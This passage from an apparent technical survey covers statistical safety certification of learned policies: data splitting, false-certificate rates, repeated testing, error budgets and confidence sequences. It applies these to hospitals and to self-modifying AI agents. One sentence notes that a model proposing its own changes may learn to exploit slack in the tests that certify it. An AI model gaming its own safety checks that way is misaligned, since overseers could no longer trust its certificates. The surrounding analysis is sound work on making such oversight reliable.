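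Work on conformal prediction, which puts error margins around a model's predictions by checking the model on held-out cases, reaches a similar conclusion. *On Optimal Data Splitting for Split Conformal Prediction* (2026) reports that an even split is generally not the best and that the right ratio depends on the learning algorithm. The best training size is roughly a fixed power of the number of held-out cases, so the best percentage to use for training can change as data accumulate. The paper suggests estimating that percentage by trying several ratios on small subsamples. An analyst who wants a certificate would have to do this with older logs or a simulator, because trying several ratios on the real test logs and keeping the one that passes would be another uncorrected search.

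How the search uses its logs can matter more than how many logs it has. *Planning for gold* (2024) simulated studies with 20 outcomes, five of which were affected by a treatment, and used 20% of the data to choose which outcomes to test. With a naive choice, the tests detected the real effects about 28% of the time, compared with 58% for a union bound on all the data. With a more careful choice using the same 20%, the tests detected them 65% of the time, close to the 66% possible with perfect knowledge of which outcomes to test. The careful method selected outcomes by standards as strict as those of the final test, much as the 2015 search predicts a policy's bound.

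### The luck of the split

Even with a good ratio, the result depends on which logs go to the search and which go to the test. Suppose only three logs show a rare treatment working well. An even split puts all three on the same side 25% of the time, leaving either the search or the test with no evidence that the treatment works. If the search gets one fifth of the logs, this happens 52% of the time, and all three logs are nearly always in the test data.

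In *Data-Efficient Pipeline for Offline Reinforcement Learning with Limited Data*, Nie, Flet-Berliac and colleagues (2022) construct a decision problem in which logs with high returns are rare. They prove that an analyst who picks the learning method and settings with the best score on a single split has a substantial chance of picking a bad combination. As each combination's score is averaged over more random splits, the chance of choosing the best one approaches 100%. They add that an 80/20 split can fail more often than an even one.

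Their remedy, called split-select-retrain, has three steps:

1. Split the logs at random several times. Each time, train every learning method on one half and score its policy on the other.
2. Pick the method with the best average score.
3. Retrain that method on all the logs and deploy the resulting policy.

In a sepsis simulator with 1,000 patients and 540 combinations of methods and settings, five splits produced policies with an average return of 6.75, compared with 7.86 for the best available policy. Two splits gave 2.40 and five-fold cross-validation gave −1.92. Five-fold cross-validation scores each policy on only a fifth of the logs, which makes importance-weighted estimates unreliable. A single split did worst, choosing almost evenly among good and bad policies over 500 repetitions. With 5,000 patients, the differences were much smaller. On one of the robot-control tasks, several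 methods, including cross-validation, already picked the best policy, so more splits could not improve the result.

Split-select-retrain does not produce a certificate, because the final policy is trained on every log and none remain to test it. Nie and colleagues acknowledge that the method gives no accurate estimate of the final policy's performance. A hospital can still use it safely by first setting test logs aside, then doing all three steps on the remaining logs, the search data. Repeated splitting makes the choice of learning method more reliable, the final policy is trained on all the search data, and one ordinary test on the untouched logs is still valid.

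The result still depends on which logs land in the test set. Two analysts with the same hospital records and the same candidate could draw different test sets and reach different conclusions, and an analyst who wants a certificate could keep drawing test sets until the candidate passes. For a fixed policy exactly at the limit, the chance of passing on at least one of ten random test sets, each with 80% of the logs, is about 15%, compared with 5% for a single test set. The chance would be higher if each split also produced a new candidate.

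Auerbach, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Testing the Fairness-Accuracy Improvability of Algorithms*, test whether some permitted algorithm would be both fairer and more accurate than the one a company uses. They split the data, search for such an algorithm and test it, repeating all three steps several times. They take the median p-value across all the splits instead of choosing one split, and conclude that an improvement exists if that median is below δ/2.

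The halved threshold makes up for repeating the test. If no improvement exists, each p-value has at most a δ/2 chance of being δ/2 or lower, so the expected share of splits with such a p-value is at most δ/2. The median is that low only if at least half of the p-values are. By Markov's inequality, the probability of this is at most (δ/2)/(1/2) = δ, however strongly the splits depend on one another. Auerbach and colleagues also prove that an analyst who reruns the procedure and reports the most favorable result is less likely to make a false finding with the combined test than with a single split.

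Each split may propose a different candidate, so a low median p-value in the combined test supports only the claim that some policy in the class meets the limit. That is enough for a regulator asking whether a company could do better. But a hospital has to deploy one policy, and the test does not certify any particular one, so the policy it picks from the splits might not meet the limit.

Cross-screening also uses both parts of the data, and it can certify particular policies. The analyst searches each half for a candidate, tests it on the other half at δ/2, and may deploy any policy that passes. By the union bound, the chance of any false certificate is at most δ. Testing at δ/2 on half of the logs gives about the same width as a union bound over 18 policies on all of them. This fits the simulations in *Cross-screening in observational studies that test many hypotheses* (2017), where cross-screening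 did worse than a union bound with ten hypotheses but better with 100 or more.

With enough data and a fixed number of hypotheses, a single split with a small planning sample beats cross-screening, because the small sample is enough to choose hypotheses well. The cross-screening paper's example has 234 matched pairs of people and 46 hypotheses, so a planning sample of a tenth of the data would be only 23 pairs, which may be too few.

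### When every candidate needs its own test data

Importance weighting lets a team test many policies on the same logs, so adding a candidate only raises the critical value. But when a system has to be run to be evaluated, each candidate needs its own runs. If a team can do 2,000 test runs of an AI agent, testing more versions leaves fewer runs for each.

Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses*, analyze this tradeoff for agents that rewrite their own prompts, code and tools while the underlying language model stays the same. With more candidates, it becomes likelier that at least one is good. But each candidate's confidence interval has a width proportional to

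√(log(8N/β) / n),

where N is the number of candidates, β is the allowed chance that any interval is wrong, and n is the number of runs per candidate. With a fixed total budget, n shrinks as N grows, so the intervals widen quickly and fewer good candidates can pass. Cai and colleagues conclude that their lower bound on the chance of adopting a good candidate need not rise with N.

In simple cases, the actual chance falls along with its lower bound, although the bound can also fall while the actual chance rises. Suppose each candidate has a 20% chance of being good, with a cost 0.1 below the limit, and bad candidates never pass. Scores have a standard deviation of 0.5, and the team divides 2,000 runs and δ = 0.05 equally among the candidates.

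| Versions tested | Runs for each | Chance of certifying a good version |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,000 | 20% |
| 5 | 400 | 65% |
| 10 | 200 | 72% |
| 20 | 100 | 58% |
| 50 | 40 | 29% |

With one version, the test is more than precise enough, but that version probably isn't good. With 50, about ten are good, but each of those has only a 3% chance of passing. If the team could instead score all 50 on the same 2,000 logs at the same precision, it would almost certainly certify a good one. In practice, importance weighting would reduce that precision for versions that behave very differently from the one that produced the logs.

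Cai and colleagues' own experiment was short of test data. They used three methods to generate 288 modifications of an agent that solves data-science problems, and tested them on 48 problems in each of four settings. Only two of the 288 passed this test, although between 26% and 39% of each method's modifications appeared to meet the target in repeated runs on separate problems. Those percentages are very uncertain.

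One of the rejected modifications had an estimated gain of 0.146 on the problems the agent had been failing, nearly three times the required 0.05. Its lower confidence bound was only 0.038, so the agent did not adopt it. Cai and colleagues later reran it on the separate problems and obtained a lower bound of 0.055, which met the target.

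## What the error rate promises after a pass and over repeated attempts

The previous section compared the pass rates of procedures that all run at the same δ. But a hospital that hears "δ = 0.05" could take it to mean several things:

- In any one run, the chance of a false certificate is at most 5%.
- At most 5% of the certificates that hospitals receive are false.
- A hospital that runs the procedure every month has at most a 5% chance of ever receiving a false certificate.

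The proofs in the earlier sections cover only a single run. The share of certificates that are false can be much higher than δ, and so can the chance of at least one false certificate over many runs.

### How many certificates are false

Suppose 1,000 hospitals each test one candidate policy on held-out logs at δ = 0.05. In 900 hospitals, the candidate is unsafe, just over the cost limit, and passes 5% of the time. In the other 100, it is safe and passes half the time. On average, the tests certify 45 unsafe policies and 50 safe ones. The 45 false certificates go to 4.5% of the hospitals, which is below δ, but they make up 47% of the 95 certificates issued.

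In general, let q be the share of candidates over the limit, a the chance that one of them passes, and p the chance that a safe one passes. Then

share of certificates that are false = qa / (qa + (1 − q)p).

The table changes one part of the example at a time. It assumes normally distributed estimates, so a safe candidate that passes half the time is 1.645 standard errors below the limit.

| Change to the example | Candidates certified | Certificates that are false |
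|---|---|---|
| None | 9.5% | 47% |
| Half of the candidates are unsafe instead of 90% | 27.5% | 9% |
| δ = 0.01 | 3.4% | 27% |
| Four times as many test logs | 14% | 32% |
| Unsafe candidates are one standard error over the limit | 5.4% | 7% |

A better search greatly reduces the share of certificates that are false, because fewer of the candidates that reach the test are unsafe. An overfitted search raises that share without raising the error rate of the held-out test. More logs help less in this example, because candidates right at the limit still pass 5% of the time.

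The last row makes the 47% less alarming. Policies far over the limit rarely pass, so most false certificates go to policies that exceed it only slightly. If the limit is a 10% complication rate, a hospital may not care much about a policy with a rate of 10.1%.

At most a fraction δ of runs end in a false certificate, so the share of certificates that are false is at most δ divided by the pass rate. If a procedure certifies something in half of its runs at δ = 0.05, at most 10% of its certificates are false. In the example, the limit is 0.05/0.095, or 53%.

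### Measured rates in certified safety curation

In *Certified Safety Curation*, Haroon and Fleming (2026) measured how far the two rates can diverge. Their method filters a simulated robot's training data. A model trained on comparisons of short clips scores each recorded episode for safety. The method keeps the episodes that score above a threshold and trains a policy to imitate them.

To choose the threshold, the method draws 200 episodes at random and checks only whether each one went over its cost budget. It then applies fixed-sequence testing, starting with the top 15% of episodes and widening as far as the top 70%. It certifies the last selection before a test fails. The certificate states that at most 25% of the selected episodes went over budget, with δ = 0.1.

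Haroon and Fleming prove that the chance of issuing a certificate and being wrong is at most δ, and they point out that this doesn't limit the chance of being wrong once a certificate exists. To check both rates, they redrew the 200 episodes 2,000 times for each of three trained scoring models on 14 tasks. Some of the results were:

| Task | Draws that gave a certificate | Draws that gave a false certificate | Certificates that were false |
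|---|---|---|---|
| CarRun | 100% | 0.3% | 0% |
| PointGoal1 | 65% | 4.3% | 7% |
| Walker2d | 49% | 0.2% | 0% |
| HalfCheetah | 24% | 4.7% | 20% |
| Swimmer | 10% | 0.4% | 3% |
| PointGoal2 | 5% | 4.7% | 100% |
| Ant | 0.4% | 0.4% | 100% |

At most 7.8% of draws produced a false certificate in any setting, including tests with other sample sizes. But on PointGoal2 and Ant every certificate was false, because even the best-scoring episodes broke the 25% limit. A low pass rate is a warning sign, though not proof of a problem. Swimmer also produced few certificates, since its cleanest selection was barely inside the limit, but nearly all of them were true.

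A user with one sample of 200 episodes cannot redraw it 2,000 times, so Haroon and Fleming estimate the pass rate from that sample by counting how many of the sampled episodes in the top 15% went over budget. This count is enough because the method certifies something exactly when it passes its first test. They then divide δ by a conservative version of the estimate to get an upper bound on the probability that the certificate is false.

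This ceiling held in all 24 cases where at least a tenth of draws gave a certificate. It held in only one of the other 16, which are the cases where users most need it. On PointGoal2, the ceiling averaged 65% when the true figure was 100%. The cause is again the winner's curse. A bad data set gets a certificate only when the sample looks cleaner than the data set is, and the same sample then makes the pass rate look too high.

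The choice of correction also affects how often a policy passes. On PointGoal1, the union bound and Holm's method, applied to the 12 possible thresholds, gave a certificate in 29.5% of draws, compared with 65.4% for fixed-sequence testing. On Walker2d the figures were 29.5% and 51.1%. All three methods kept the rate of false certificates below δ, but a higher pass rate also lowers the upper bound on the share of certificates that are false, from 34% to 15% on PointGoal1.

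None of these certificates covers the policy that the robot learns. On Swimmer, one uncertified selection was well inside the limit, with only 14.5% of its episodes over budget, but the policy trained on it had an average cost of 59 against a budget of 20. But across all 15 tasks, the learned policies met their budgets on 12, even though the method certified the training data on only four. Haroon and Fleming had to run the policies to certify them, and a bound on average cost then passed on ten tasks.

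### Whether users need the rate among certificates

A patient whose hospital has just adopted a certified policy wants to know how likely that certificate is to be false. It does not help her to know that most hospitals with bad candidates got no certificate. A regulator who approves hundreds of policies a year also wants to know how likely a certificate is to be false.

No procedure can guarantee a low share of false certificates in every situation. If every candidate is over the limit, any certificate is false, so the procedure can avoid a 100% share only by certifying nothing. A procedure that never certified a policy slightly over the limit could hardly ever certify one slightly under it, because the two produce almost the same logs. Any useful figure for this share therefore depends on how often searches produce safe candidates. The regulator could estimate that by checking how previously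 approved policies turned out, but a single hospital usually can't.

Statisticians have a related dispute about whether to control the error rate conditional on selection, where the condition is that a policy was chosen for testing, not that it passed. Goeman and Solari quote Kuffner and Young (2018), who hold that valid inference after a selection must control the error rate given the selection that was made. Other statisticians prefer to control the error rate averaged over all selections, which can give more powerful tests. Goeman and Solari side with the second group and note that the conditional standard is stricter.

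A held-out test meets the stricter standard because its proof holds for whichever candidate the search produces, but a union bound on all the logs does not. Suppose a hospital has two unrelated policies, one at the limit and one three standard errors below it, and tests the one with the lower estimate using a union bound at δ = 0.05. The policy at the limit has the lower estimate only 1.7% of the time, but when it does, it passes 39% of the time. The overall chance of a false certificate is still only 0.7%. With a held-out test, the policy at the limit would pass 5% of the time even after the search had picked it.

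For a hospital with one certificate, the practical course is to treat δ as a property of the procedure and also check how often similar searches pass. If they rarely pass, a second test on new logs is worth the wait. In the opening example, retesting the 95 certified policies on new logs would leave about 25 safe policies and two unsafe ones, cutting the share of false certificates from 47% to 8%, but it would also reject half of the safe policies.

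### Daedalus and repeated improvement

Hospitals and companies keep collecting logs, so they have reason to run the procedure again. Thomas and colleagues included an algorithm for this in their 2015 paper and called it Daedalus, after the mythical inventor who urged his son Icarus to be careful. It keeps a list of certified policies, which at first contains only the existing one, and repeats these steps:

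1. Run the policy on the list with the best estimated performance, and record a new batch of logs.
2. Add a fifth of the batch to the search data and the rest to the test data.
3. Search for a candidate and test it, as in the single-run algorithm.
4. If the candidate passes and looks better than every policy on the list, add it to the list and empty the test data.

Repetition helps because better policies produce logs that are more informative about even better policies. With 200 logs and approximate bounds on Mountain Car, a single run reached an average return of about 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1. A version of Daedalus reached between 0.7 and 0.86 with the same number of logs.

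"High Confidence Policy Improvement" put the chance of at least one false certificate in k rounds at no more than 2δ. Thomas (2017) corrected this bound to kδ in *Errata for "High Confidence Policy Improvement", ICML 2015*. Thomas's dissertation had already given the kδ bound. At δ = 0.05, the corrected bound is 50% after ten rounds, instead of 10%, and reaches 100% after 20 rounds, where it no longer guarantees anything.

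The erratum left open whether the slightly smaller bound 1 − (1 − δ)^k also holds, since the rounds share search data. It does hold if every round uses new test logs. Each candidate is then fixed before its test logs exist, so it gets a false certificate with probability at most δ, whatever happened in earlier rounds. The chance of avoiding one is therefore at least 1 − δ in each round, and multiplying these chances shows that the probability of no false certificate in k rounds is at least (1 − δ)^k. With δ = 0.05, the bound is about 40% after ten rounds and 64% after 20.

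Daedalus as printed doesn't quite satisfy this condition. It empties the test data only when it adds a policy to the list, so after a failure, the next test uses both old and new test logs. This doesn't break the kδ bound before Daedalus adds its first new policy, because a failure doesn't affect the next search. But the multiplication argument doesn't cover tests that share logs.

Thomas also notes that the error rate of the last of k rounds, taken alone, is at most δ. This is true if the analyst fixes k in advance. If she stops as soon as a policy passes, the last round always has a pass, and δ no longer bounds its error rate.

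### When reusing test data does harm

Thomas and colleagues recommend a variant, Daedalus2, that never empties the test data, so its test set keeps growing and its bounds get tighter. It also uses all the logs, including the test logs, to estimate which policy on the list is best. The drawback is that old test logs can influence a later candidate and then help to certify it.

They argue that this influence is small because an old test log affects the next candidate only indirectly. The log affects whether a policy passes, and so which policy runs next and what the new search logs contain. They expect the conservatism of the exact bound to far outweigh the resulting bias. There is no bias until the policy first changes, because the original policy produced every log up to then.

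In experiments at δ = 0.05, Daedalus2 made no errors on a small grid or in a simulation of online advertising, and its error rate on Mountain Car was below 0.6%. These results are limited evidence that the error rate is low. The performance curves for the advertising simulation average only ten trials, and ten trials without an error cannot rule out an error rate of 25%. The Mountain Car curves average 100 trials, where a single error would be 1%, so a nonzero rate below 0.6% presumably counts individual tests rather than whole trials. Over the 18 rounds in that experiment, 0.6% per test could add up to a 10% chance of at least one false certificate. The required performance was also only that of the starting policy, which had plenty of room for improvement, so the tests may have had few bad candidates to reject.

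A result from medical statistics supports the defense in some cases. *Sample splitting for valid statistical inference in target trial emulations* (Stensrud, 2026) considers researchers who design an imaginary randomized trial and then imitate it with existing patient records. If they would make the same design choice in at least a fraction 1 − ε of all possible data sets, then choosing and testing on the same data changes the coverage of a confidence interval by at most ε. This is because whenever they make their usual choice, they report the same interval as if they had fixed that choice in advance, so the two procedures can differ in at most a fraction ε of data sets.

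For a cost certificate, this means the error rate is at most δ + ε. The actual error rate is often lower. In Stensrud's example, researchers choose among four possible outcomes and report the one with the largest estimated effect. If the true effects are equal, a nominal 95% interval covers the truth 90.4% of the time. If one effect is three standard errors larger than the others, the researchers pick it 95.6% of the time and coverage is 94.5%. These intervals are two-sided, so they also allow for errors in the direction that selection makes unlikely. A one-sided 95% bound, the kind a certificate uses, would cover the truth only 81% of the time with four equal effects.

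Daedalus2 therefore does little harm when its early results are nearly certain. If the first candidate is so good that it would pass on almost any set of test logs, its pass reveals almost nothing about the particular logs the hospital has. But if a candidate would pass half the time, the policy that runs next depends heavily on the test logs.

If test logs could affect later searches only through passes and failures, each round would add one bit of information, and there would be at most 2⁹ = 512 different histories before the tenth round. Testing the tenth candidate at δ/512 would cover all of them, with a critical value of about 3.7 instead of 1.645. But Daedalus2 also uses the test logs to rank the policies on its list, so the limit of 512 histories doesn't apply to it.

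Rerunning a failed search against the same test data is more dangerous. Suppose a candidate fails, and the analyst changes the optimizer's settings, finds another candidate in the same search data and tests it on the same test logs at the full δ. If she repeats this until something passes, trying up to ten unrelated candidates at the limit gives a 40% chance of a false certificate. Stensrud's bound does not help here, because which candidate gets certified depends on the test logs and would vary from one data set to another. Testing each of the ten at δ/10 would fix this, but only if she learns nothing from the test logs except that each candidate failed.

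Using new test data each time doesn't remove the problem of repeated attempts. In *Safe Evaluation For Offline Learning* (2022), Radi, Hanna and colleagues monitored a policy during training on Mountain Car. In each of up to ten rounds, they drew 300 new logs, trained on 20 and used the other 280 to calculate a 95% lower bound on return. They considered the policy ready for deployment in the first round where that bound exceeded the behavior policy's estimated return.

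Radi and colleagues use new logs for every test to avoid the multiple comparisons problem. This keeps each test from being biased toward the policy it evaluates, but they don't divide δ among the rounds. If the policy stayed exactly at the limit for all ten rounds, the chance of at least one false certificate would again be 40%. Their bootstrap bounds are also only approximate, and the comparison doesn't allow for error in the behavior policy's estimated return.

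### Spreading δ over many attempts

An analyst who knows that there will be at most ten attempts can use δ/10 for each. If the number is unknown, she can use shares that shrink fast enough to add up to δ. One choice for the kth attempt is

δₖ = δ / (k(k + 1)).

These shares add up to δ because 1/(k(k + 1)) = 1/k − 1/(k + 1), so the intermediate terms cancel. With δ = 0.05, the first attempt gets 0.025 (critical value 1.96) and the tenth gets 0.00045 (critical value 3.32). For an 80% chance of passing, a good policy needs about 2.8 times as many test logs on the tenth attempt as in a single test at the full δ, and about 4.5 times as many on the hundredth.

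If each attempt uses new test logs, this keeps the chance of any false certificate at or below δ, however many attempts the hospital makes. After each test, the hospital can add that test's logs to the search data, because later tests will not use them.

*SGM* (2025), short for Statistical Gödel Machine, proves a general version of this result for AI systems that modify themselves. Before each confirming test, the system sets an error level αₖ, which may depend on everything that has happened so far. If the levels always add up to at most δ, and each test has an error rate of at most αₖ given the whole history before it, then the chance of ever accepting a harmful or useless change is at most δ. The tests don't have to be independent. Changes that the system drops before a confirming test use none of the error budget δ, so a careful search saves error budget as well as data.

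The hardest requirement to meet is that each test be valid given the history. A system that reruns the same benchmark after receiving the scores doesn't meet it, however small the significance levels are.

### Bounds that allow for stopping at any time

A hospital might also test one fixed policy repeatedly as logs come in and stop when it passes. Suppose the policy is exactly at the limit, and the hospital tests it at δ = 0.05 after each of ten equal batches, using all the logs so far. The chance that it passes at least once is about 17%. This is lower than the 40% for ten independent tests because the repeated tests share most of their logs, but it approaches 100% as the number of tests grows.

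For exactly ten equally spaced looks, a critical value of about 2.3 would bring the error rate back to 5%, compared with 2.58 for the union bound. A confidence sequence removes the need to plan the number of looks. It is a series of bounds U₁, U₂, U₃ and so on, one for each number of logs, with the property that

P(Uₙ < J(π) for at least one n) ≤ δ.

An ordinary bound gives this guarantee for each n separately, but a confidence sequence gives it for all n at once, so the hospital can check the result after each log and stop at any time.

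*PACE* (2026) uses a test of this kind to decide whether an AI agent should adopt a change to itself. It runs the current and changed versions on the same tasks and ignores tasks on which both succeed or both fail. A running score, E, starts at 1. It rises when only the changed version succeeds (a win) and falls when only the current one does (a loss). For example, a win could multiply E by 1.5 and a loss by 0.5. If the change is no improvement, wins are no more likely than losses, so E does not grow on average. Ville's inequality, which extends Markov's inequality from a single moment to a whole sequence, then limits the chance that E ever reaches 1/α to at most α. At α = 0.05, the agent adopts the change when E reaches 20, which takes at least eight wins with these multipliers.

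The advantage over a test with a fixed sample size is flexibility. In the *PACE* experiments, a fixed-size test did equally well when the improvement was obvious. For smaller improvements, a sample size chosen in advance could be too small to detect them or so large that it wasted runs.

The guarantee in *PACE* covers each proposed change separately. An agent that tries 100 worthless changes at α = 0.05 could adopt up to five of them on average. A system that tests many policies and checks each one repeatedly needs an error budget to correct for the number of policies and a confidence sequence to correct for the repeated checks.

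Neither correction covers a policy chosen from the same logs used to test it. A confidence sequence, like an ordinary bound, is valid only if the analyst fixed the policy before seeing those logs, so she still needs held-out logs or a correction for the search over policies.

### Certifying AI systems that modify themselves

*Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (2026) combines the two corrections. A language model with fixed weights proposes changes to the software around it, such as how many steps it may take and what strategic guidance it receives. The system tests each proposal with a method that remains valid however often it checks the results, and gives each successive proposal a smaller share of one overall error budget. If the evidence is unclear or the budget has run out, the system keeps its current settings.

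The paper doesn't prove that the combination is safe, although each statistical part has its own published proof. The model that proposes the changes may learn to exploit any slack in the tests. A change can also alter the tasks or situations the agent later meets, so that the test data no longer represent them. A hospital has a similar problem if a new dosing rule changes which patients its doctors refer.

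*RubricWorld* (2026) offers a more limited guarantee, which does not extend across successive revisions. It revises the written instructions that a language model follows when grading answers, and tests each revision on answers it has not used before. A revision must correct at least 80% of the errors it targets and spoil no more than 8% of the decisions that were right. The method divides the error rate among these requirements. The earlier argument about policies with several limits shows that this is unnecessary if a revision must meet all of them. The method makes no correction for successive revisions, although the paper acknowledges that a guarantee across rounds would require dividing the error rate further.

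### Limits on average cost

Some methods drop the confidence level and promise that cost stays under the limit on average. Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Policy Control*, start with a policy known to be safe, π₀, and a new one, π, trained for better performance. They blend the two by capping how much likelier than π₀ the deployed policy may be to take any action:

π_β(a|s) is proportional to the smaller of π(a|s) and β · π₀(a|s).

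As β increases, the policy moves from π₀ toward π. The method starts with a small β and raises it while an importance-weighted estimate of cost stays under the limit. The estimate includes one imaginary log with the largest possible cost, B, as a safety margin. The method uses part of the existing data to train π and the rest to set β.

With L as the cost limit, the guarantee is

average cost ≤ L + max(L, B − L) · ε,

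where ε measures how much the chosen β would change, in relative terms, if one log were different. This is another use of stability, but it comes from the way the method picks β and needs no added noise. If L = 0.2, B = 1 and ε = 0.05, the average cost is at most 0.24.

The average covers both new patients and the random draw of the logs. Suppose a procedure returned a policy with a cost of 0.1 for half of possible data sets and 0.3 for the other half. Its average cost would be 0.2, so it would meet a limit of L = 0.2 on the average, even though half of the hospitals using it would get a policy over the limit. A certificate at δ = 0.05 allows at most 5% of data sets to produce a policy over the limit, but it doesn't restrict how high the cost of those policies can be. If they had a cost of 1 and the other 95% were exactly at the limit, the average would be 0.24.

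Using an average to guarantee a limit on a policy's cost with high probability requires the average to be far below that limit. By Markov's inequality, an average cost of 0.2 guarantees only that a policy's cost has at most a 50% chance of exceeding 0.4. To guarantee that the cost exceeds 0.2 at most 5% of the time, the average would have to be 0.01.

A guarantee on the average error rate is weaker than a high-probability guarantee, but it allows less cautious policies. In a test on medical questions, Prinster and colleagues filtered out claims that a language model had probably got wrong, while limiting the average share of false claims among those that remained. Their method kept more of the true claims than Learn then Test, by Angelopoulos and colleagues, which was more cautious because it gives a high-probability guarantee. In a simulated search for useful molecules, more than 80% of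 the proposed sequences became unusable when no limit was set. Moderate limits reduced that share and led to slightly better designs, probably because the search wasted fewer trials.

A bound on the average loss also extends more easily to repeated attempts. If each of ten deployments has an average loss of at most 0.2, their total loss is at most 2 on average, with no correction for the number of deployments. This suits a company whose small losses add up over many campaigns better than it suits a hospital where a single bad policy could do serious harm before anyone noticed.

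The theorem assumes exact importance weights, which take too long to compute when the logs come from several rounds of policies that depended on earlier results. Prinster and colleagues approximate them by treating past policies as a single mixture and estimate the largest possible weight from a sample. The proof doesn't cover these approximations, though in their experiments the cost stayed close to the chosen limits.
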